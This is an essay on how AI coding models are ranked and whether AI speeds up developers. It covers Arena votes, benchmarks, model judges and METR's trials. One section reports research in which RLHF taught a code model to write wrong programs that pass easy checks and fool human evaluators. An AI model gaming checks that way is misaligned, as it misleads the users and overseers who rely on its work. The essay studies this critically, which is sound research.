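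At the end of 2025, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) had 82,171 votes on 33 models, and its top model was rated 1512. By 19 June 2026, it had 391,241 votes on 90 models, with Claude Fable 5 rated 1654 and GLM-5.2 rated 1593. Fable 5's 61-point lead means it should win about 59% of votes against GLM-5.2. If the scale stayed fixed over those six months, Fable 5 should also win about 69% of votes against December's top model.

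Arena's separate ranking for coding looks very different. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had 1552 points in the first week of September, and Claude Fable 5 had 1551. Voters had no overall preference between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, although Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and Fable 5 had scored 95%. Perhaps both models could handle most of the voters' questions, or perhaps the voters could not see the difference. The article warns that the scores reflect subjective preference and do not measure ability.

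Arena has since added the *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks models using records of people working with coding agents instead of side-by-side votes. It covered 1,064,228 sessions by 22 November and combines four signals: whether the agent completed the task, whether the user praised it or complained, how well it responded to steering, and how reliably it used the command line. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2, 1,346 to 1,338. Fable's large overall lead must therefore come mainly from the other three signals, which include the user's opinion.

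### What sways a vote

In spring 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons, and found two new biases in the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that people favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier part of the conversation. If the left-hand answer won 53% of votes between two equal models, its position would give it an advantage of about 21 points. That advantage should mostly cancel out if every model appears on the left half the time, but the advantage from the earlier conversation wouldn't cancel out in the same way.

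Arena corrected for both by adding a term for each to the rating model. It applied the corrections to its text, vision, search and document rankings, and did not mention its code rankings. It has a similar adjustment, called style control, for the length and formatting of written answers. Visual polish would be harder to correct for, because software can't measure it as simply as it counts words and headings, and because a person who asked for an attractive page may reasonably prefer the more attractive one.

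*CriterAlign* (2026) compared people's reasons for choosing between pieces of code with a model judge's reasons. People put more weight on interface design and visual correctness than the judge did, and less on the code's structure and efficiency. When both solutions were correct, people cared more about completeness than about maintainability. A language model wrote this summary of the differences, so it is a plausible description of voters rather than a measurement. But it is consistent with the Qwen team's earlier finding that raters without a checklist tended to prefer impressive pages that didn't work properly.

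The form of an answer also matters. In *Generative UI* (2026), raters compared several ways of answering the same prompts. Websites made by human experts rated highest, at 1800.3, followed by interfaces generated by a model, at 1736.2. Both beat ordinary formatted answers and plain text. Under the rating formula, the experts' websites would beat the generated interfaces about 59% of the time. The answers differed in content as well as form, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of looks.

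People's opinions of coding agents may also be less settled than they seem. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, took recorded work sessions from 16 users and simulated how three different agents would have handled them. After reading the simulations, 14 of the 16 users changed their ranking of the agents, and 10 changed their first choice. If they had picked their second ranking at random from the six possible orders, about 13 would have changed their ranking and about 11 their first choice. The initial rankings therefore predicted the later ones about as well as chance. However, the simulations may have been wrong, and 16 people is a small group.

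### Do the better-looking applications work better?

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured looks and usability separately in *WebCraftBench*. They took 369 real requests from an internal copy of Code Arena at the Chinese company Tencent and had 17 models each build an application for every request. An agent then tested each application for up to 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 scored appearance from up to five screenshots and usability from the record of what happened when the agent clicked and typed.

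Across individual applications, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For scores with a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation r means that the better-looking of two randomly chosen applications is also the more usable one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.36 this is about 62%, so someone who chose by looks alone would pick the less usable application nearly two times in five.

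When Liu and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all its applications, the correlation rose to 0.85, which corresponds to about 82%. Models that make attractive applications tend to make usable ones, even though the looks of any one application are a poor guide to its usability. This helps explain how a ranking built from thousands of superficial votes can still be informative. But the same judge gave both scores, so a good overall impression may have raised both and made the link look stronger than it is.

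Some models were also exceptions. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly first for appearance but sixth for usability. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax-M3 scored almost the same for appearance (41.5 and 41.4 out of 100), but DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 58.4 for usability and MiniMax-M3 scored 52.3, the lowest of any model.

The researchers also describe a vote in which appearance seems to have outweighed function. Two models had each built a Sudoku game. One version had a polished page but crashed when the player entered the main game. The other looked sparse but worked. The voter chose the one that crashed. The record doesn't show whether the voter saw the crash and didn't mind it, or never entered the main game.

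### Training on approval

Voters can do more harm if developers use their approval as a reward, because training then favours whatever convinces people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The programming part of the study used Deepseek-Coder-7B, which is small and old by present standards.

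Wen and colleagues first trained the model on correct solutions to contest problems that each came with about 34 unit tests, and then used reinforcement learning. They didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train with, so they approximated those verdicts. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. The correlation between human verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49.

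Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on tests they made up, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Share of wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

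The share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, but the share that were correct barely rose. Nine of the ten students made more errors than before. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

The wrong programs looked worse after the training, so this result does not show that models learn to write code that looks good. The programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. The students could no longer follow the code, so they relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of those. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the evaluator's checks, while the one written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed the evaluator's checks. Like someone who tries the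 faulty median function on [1, 2, 3], the students ran the code on cases that were too easy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model got better at the task, and its remaining errors fooled people much less often.

In the study's second part, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. This appeared to produce the same effect, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in its code. The software cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the answer. The scoring model wasn't given the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. After Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one version of the experiment and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy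 from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in the programming part. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model toward dense, unreadable code. They did not repeat the programming training or the study with people. They accept that optimising for human approval can encourage models to mislead.

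The story experiment is therefore poor evidence of what normal training does. The programming result is more credible, because rewarding a model for passing two easy tests can obviously teach it to write programs that pass only easy tests. But the size of the effect is uncertain, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049. The result is also weak evidence about current models, because their developers reward them for passing many more than two tests.

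### Evidence that votes carry information

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, asked what voters on LMArena were responding to. Their paper was first called *Vibe Checker*, after the "vibe check" in which a user decides whether code feels right. They suspected that users care about instructions that ordinary tests ignore. For example, a user might ask for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers using a loop. A function that calls itself can return the right numbers and pass every test without following the instruction to use a loop.

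The researchers collected 30 instructions of this kind, such as a maximum line length or a particular style of documentation, and wrote a program to check each one. They added five instructions to each of 1,140 everyday programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems, and tested 31 models. They then compared the results with the models' ratings from more than 800,000 votes on coding. To see which mixture of skills fitted the votes best, they varied the weight α in

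score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × functional correctness

On everyday tasks, a score combining instruction following and correctness best predicted the models' ratings when instruction following had a weight of 40%. It best predicted the models' order when that weight was 70%. The best weights for contest problems were similar. Taken alone, instruction following predicted the order better than correctness did on everyday tasks, while correctness predicted it better on contest problems.

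This is decent evidence that votes depend on more than appearance. Models whose code works and follows instructions get more votes, and Zhong and colleagues reached the same conclusion with and without LMArena's adjustment for style. The exact weights are less reliable. The best mixture can never do worse than either component alone, because α can be 0 or 1, and a best weight that moves from 40% to 70% depending on the statistic isn't a precise estimate. The comparison is also between models, and good models tend to be good at several things, so it does not show that a voter choosing between two programs picked the correct one.

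Trying to please the user in this way made the models' code slightly less likely to work. With five extra instructions, pass rates fell by about 6% on average, although none of the instructions was meant to change what the code did. Even the best model followed all five on only 46.75% of the everyday tasks.

Votes don't always match test results, either. Zhong and colleagues point to Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between suggested snippets of code. Its ranking of models correlated weakly or even negatively with their scores on popular benchmarks. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the programmers wanted things the benchmarks didn't measure or simply chose badly.

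### Model judges in place of people

Collecting votes is slow, so researchers often have a model do the judging, as Castillo did for his pelicans without checking it much against human opinion. Liu and colleagues did check theirs. They took 197 votes from Tencent's internal site, and their judge preferred the same application as the human in 168 cases, or 85.3%. Agreement was much higher when the judge saw a clear difference:

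| Gap between the two overall scores (standardised) | Pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 | 65 | 74% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 87% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 87% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98% |

The only disagreement in the last row is over the Sudoku game. The judge's ranking of the 17 models also correlated closely with Code Arena's (0.89).

Agreement with the votes as people first cast them may have been a little lower than these figures, because six annotators had reviewed the original votes and corrected those they considered careless. Agreement also doesn't prove that either the judge or the voters chose the application that worked. Appearance makes up a third of the judge's overall score, and a judge that shared the voters' bias toward polished applications would agree with them more often.

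A model used as a judge may also favour itself or related models. Claude Opus 4.8 judged a set of models that included itself, and came sixth. When Liu and colleagues gave the scoring to Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, Opus 4.8 came seventh and 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order, so the ranking seems to depend little on which of the two models judged. But the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7, so a score of 70 is hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it.

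Judges can also be too generous. In the full procedure, one model first argues for the application, another looks for defects, and a third checks both against the evidence before scoring. Average scores were 15.5 points lower for appearance and 8.5 points lower for usability than when a judge scored straight away. Lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate, but with a difference this large, the judge that scored straight away had probably missed some defects.

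Running the application should help, because a judge that only reads the code may give credit for features users cannot reach. For example, one broken button on the first page can block every feature behind it. But an agent that runs the application may also miss features that work. To limit this, Liu and colleagues tracked which parts of the code had run and gave the agent hints about the rest. In a test on 360 applications, the number in which the agent had run less than 90% of the functions fell from 139 to 99. Many of the applications it still could not explore properly had faults that would also have stopped a human user.

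Liu and colleagues did not test a judge that saw only screenshots or code on the same 197 votes, so they can't say how much clicking improved their own judge's verdicts. The best sign that clicking matters comes from the Qwen team's training runs, described earlier, in which a judge that saw only code and screenshots rewarded longer and longer code, while one that operated the page did not.

### When looking is enough

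Looking is the right way to test a drawing, and people are better at it than most automatic measures. In *DOne* (2026), which compared ways of turning a design into a web page, human evaluators strongly penalised small local faults in the image, while CLIP's similarity scores were much less sensitive to them. In a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, a gap between the frame and the wheel is a fault of this kind, but viewers still have to look for it, and details such as the pelican's hat and scarf can distract them.

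A voter can judge a web page's layout, colours and readability by looking at it. To judge whether the page works, the voter has to use it and try more than the most obvious actions. In Vision2Web, agents often left out error cases, which a voter with two minutes to spare is least likely to test.

Security is a case where even using the page normally isn't enough. Here are two ways for an online shop to look up a customer's orders:

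```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", [email])
```

Both versions return the right orders when a visitor types an ordinary address. The first pastes whatever the visitor typed into the command. If someone types `' OR '1'='1`, the command requests every order where the customer's address is blank or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the visitor gets all the shop's orders. The second version treats the same text as an address and finds no orders. The two pages look identical, so no voter would notice the difference without attacking them. *Vibe Coding* (2025) recommends examining the code with analysis tools, testing the running program, and auditing the outside software it depends on.

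Rare inputs cause a similar problem, even when nobody is malicious. If a shop miscalculates one order in 500, a voter who places two test orders will almost certainly see nothing wrong. At 5,000 orders a day, the shop will miscalculate about ten a day.

Maintenance problems are invisible simply because they haven't happened yet. A voter on Arena leaves after choosing a page, but someone who keeps the page might have to add a second currency six months later, and only then find out that the model wrote the price calculation in seven places.

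## Does AI make developers as productive as they feel?

Developers who use AI every day can misjudge whether it saves them time, even though they see far more of its work than a voter on Arena does. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The models in that trial are long out of date, and METR's newer data suggest that AI now speeds developers up, but the trial is still good evidence of how wrong such impressions can be.

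### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

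When the flip allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their own working time, including time spent on changes after another developer had reviewed the work, so handing in sloppy code quickly would not have helped much. The researchers then calculated

effect on time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

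If tasks take 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, the effect is +19%. That was the trial's result, and nobody had expected it:

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

Random assignment matters because developers choosing for themselves might give AI the routine tasks and do the hard ones by hand. The tasks done with AI would then take less time even if AI made no difference. Randomizing makes the two groups of tasks equally hard on average, though not necessarily in any one trial. In this trial, the tasks done with AI took 34% longer in the raw figures. Judging by the developers' earlier forecasts, those tasks were also slightly harder, and adjusting for this reduced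 the slowdown to 19%.

The developers also had to define each task before the flip. Some earlier field studies counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests, and found gains of 14% to 51%. AI can raise those counts even when no more work gets done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. METR's developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines might have reported a large gain from the same tasks.

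### Why slower work felt faster

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the model's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt quicker, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

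The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times. Since they were free not to use AI, some of the slowdown must have come from using it when it didn't help.

The trial covered conditions that were hard for AI. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large, with strict standards and many unwritten rules. Becker and colleagues wrote that the result did not rule out large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They asked developers to split up tasks longer than two hours, and studied only programming. People who relied heavily on AI may also have been less likely to sign up.

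The models were improving quickly even then. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant who works on the LessWrong website's code could believe that AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe that the newer models did.

### A second trial that fewer people wanted to join

In August 2025 METR started a larger experiment with newer tools. It had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

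| Group | Effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results is clearly different from zero, though the change from +19% to −18% is more convincing. If the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. But the ten developers who came back may not be typical of the original 16.

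METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit of AI, because people increasingly refused to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

An invented example shows what this can do to a result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks:

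| Tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary ones | 2 | 2.2 |
| Two that suit AI very well | 10 | 2 |

All ten tasks would take 36 hours without AI and 21.6 with it, a saving of 40%. But the developer doesn't want to risk spending ten hours on a task that AI could do in two, so they submit only the eight ordinary tasks to the trial. Those take 16 hours without AI and 17.6 with it, so AI appears to make work 10% slower. Using a fair coin flip to decide which tasks are done with AI doesn't correct for this, because it covers only the tasks the developer submitted.

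Developers can also abandon tasks after the coin flip that decides whether they can use AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, work without AI would look faster than it really was.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. Many developers now worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

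One weakness in METR's argument is that the developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and they had been wrong in the first trial about whether it helped at all. The later data give some reason to trust their expectations more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and estimates speedups of 5% to 25% depending on context, with larger gains where developers expected large savings. One calculation gave 20%, but it deliberately assumed high speedups to explore the effect of the missing work and was not meant as a best guess.

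In the February update, METR wrote that developers were probably faster with AI than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that AI speeds developers up. It says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", but calls the trial method unreliable.

The method is hard to fix. METR could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, so developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks. But even more people would refuse to join if they risked working for weeks without AI, and comparing developers gives less precise results than comparing tasks. METR could also set the tasks itself, but they would be less realistic. It is also considering short, intensive experiments with higher pay.

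### More code, but how much more software?

Using companies' own records avoids the problem of recruiting volunteers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data on about 700,000 workers at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams.

Chen and Stratton compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Suppose adopters went from 100 finished tasks a month to 115, while the others went from 100 to 110. They would attribute only the extra five to AI. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which makes the comparison less reliable than random assignment. Chen and Stratton argue that the assumption is plausible because the time a company needs for legal approval, security checks and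 pilots has little to do with how fast its output is growing.

They looked separately at agents and at assistants, which only suggest code as a person types:

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

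The last row counts tasks that companies had marked as resolved in Jira, a work-tracking system. This count would understate output if companies used AI to take on bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton checked for this by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

Much of the gap between code written and work finished seems to arise in review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Review times rose 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on the study. Longer waits need not reduce how much work is finished each month, but revisions take time that the author and reviewer could have spent on other work.

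The headline of Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) goes further than the evidence, because it treats a gain too small to detect as no gain. Chen and Stratton's estimates for agents rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, but their data are compatible with a rise of 8%, which would be valuable to most companies. Their figures also average over heavy users of the tools and engineers who hardly used them. The data end in March 2026, before the release of the current models.

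### Google and OpenAI measure their own staff

AI companies have the newest models and staff who know how to use them, so large gains should appear there first. In October 2026, AI was writing over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement (around 75%) rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

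Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the source of those figures, nevertheless found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The share of changes done largely by AI doubled in five months without noticeably speeding up the laboratory's overall progress. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of productivity. Research also involves choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting results, and faster coding doesn't shorten those steps by the same amount.

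A smaller example comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes programs, tests them automatically and improves the best ones. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made one of the matrix calculations in Gemini 23% faster, which reduced the model's training time by about 1%. Someone who heard only the first figure would expect a much larger reduction in training time.

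Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic. In late November, he told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks. DeepTech adds that agents now control part of the computing power for Gemini research and run experiments on their own, but can't yet develop a model from start to finish.

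Kavukcuoglu's statement doesn't necessarily contradict the October finding. AI can do a large part of the work behind a new model without making it arrive much sooner, if people would otherwise have done the same work or if something else limits the pace. He also said that the team had chosen the research directions behind the recent gains six or seven months earlier, so the research took longer than the five weeks over which the four releases came out. He didn't estimate how much time AI had saved. Both sources also have an interest in their answer. A safety report is more reassuring if AI isn't speeding up its own development, while an executive describing his company's comeback benefits if AI seems to be speeding it up.

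OpenAI has published a more direct measure. DeepTech reports that on its research and development tasks that take people two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Such a rise can matter more than it seems, because developers pay for failures as well. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, checking the agent's attempt takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the developer redoes every failed task by hand, the expected time is

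c + (1 − p) × T

On average, the agent saves time only if its success rate is greater than the checking time divided by the time the task takes without AI. For a three-hour task that takes an hour to check, the agent has to succeed more than a third of the time. At a 23% success rate, the developer would need about 3.3 hours on average, 10% longer than without AI. At 46%, the developer would need about 2.6 hours, 13% less than without AI. The one-hour checking time is invented, but the example shows how a better model can turn a slowdown into a speedup while still failing more than half the time.

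Code that only looks good also affects this calculation, because a developer can reject an obvious failure in a minute but may need an hour to find a mistake in code that reads well. If better-looking mistakes raise c as quickly as better models raise p, the developer saves no time.

### What developers' own estimates are worth

Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time, but the trial found that it had slowed them down. To estimate the time saved, they had to imagine doing the same task without AI. The trial's measurement also relied on times that developers reported, but these were for work they had just done. They could record those times as they worked, and METR could compare them with screen recordings.

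Records of sessions with agents have a similar problem. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its own staff to estimate how long their work with Claude Code would have taken by hand, and got time savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. It treats these factors as a soft upper bound, with the true gain in productivity probably much lower. One reason is that AI doesn't help with everything. If an agent makes half of someone's work ten times as fast, all of the work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so the person is only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

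People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the researcher wouldn't have done it, so the time saved is much greater than the value gained. For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, it asked how much more value they were creating with AI, as well as how much faster they were.

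Self-reports may not measure change well, because the amount people overestimate by probably varies as the news and each release change their expectations. Developers' choices are somewhat better evidence than their estimates. Participants in METR's second trial turned down paid work because they would have had to do it without AI, so they clearly valued the tools. But they may have valued them for making work easier as well as faster, just as people who vote for a web page may prefer it for reasons other than whether it works.

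The measured effect of AI on developers' speed has probably changed from a slowdown to a speedup since early 2025. The developers METR tested twice were slower with AI in the first trial and faster in the second, and the most obvious bias in the second trial would understate the gain. Some participants said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI, so some of the time saved may not have been on equivalent work. The size of the gain is much less certain. METR's estimates for late 2025 are 4% and 18%, and at the companies Chen and Stratton studied, the rise in finished work was too small to distinguish from zero. Both studies mostly or entirely predate the models of autumn 2026. OpenAI's figures suggest that agents have become considerably more reliable since then, but they don't measure how much sooner people finish their work.
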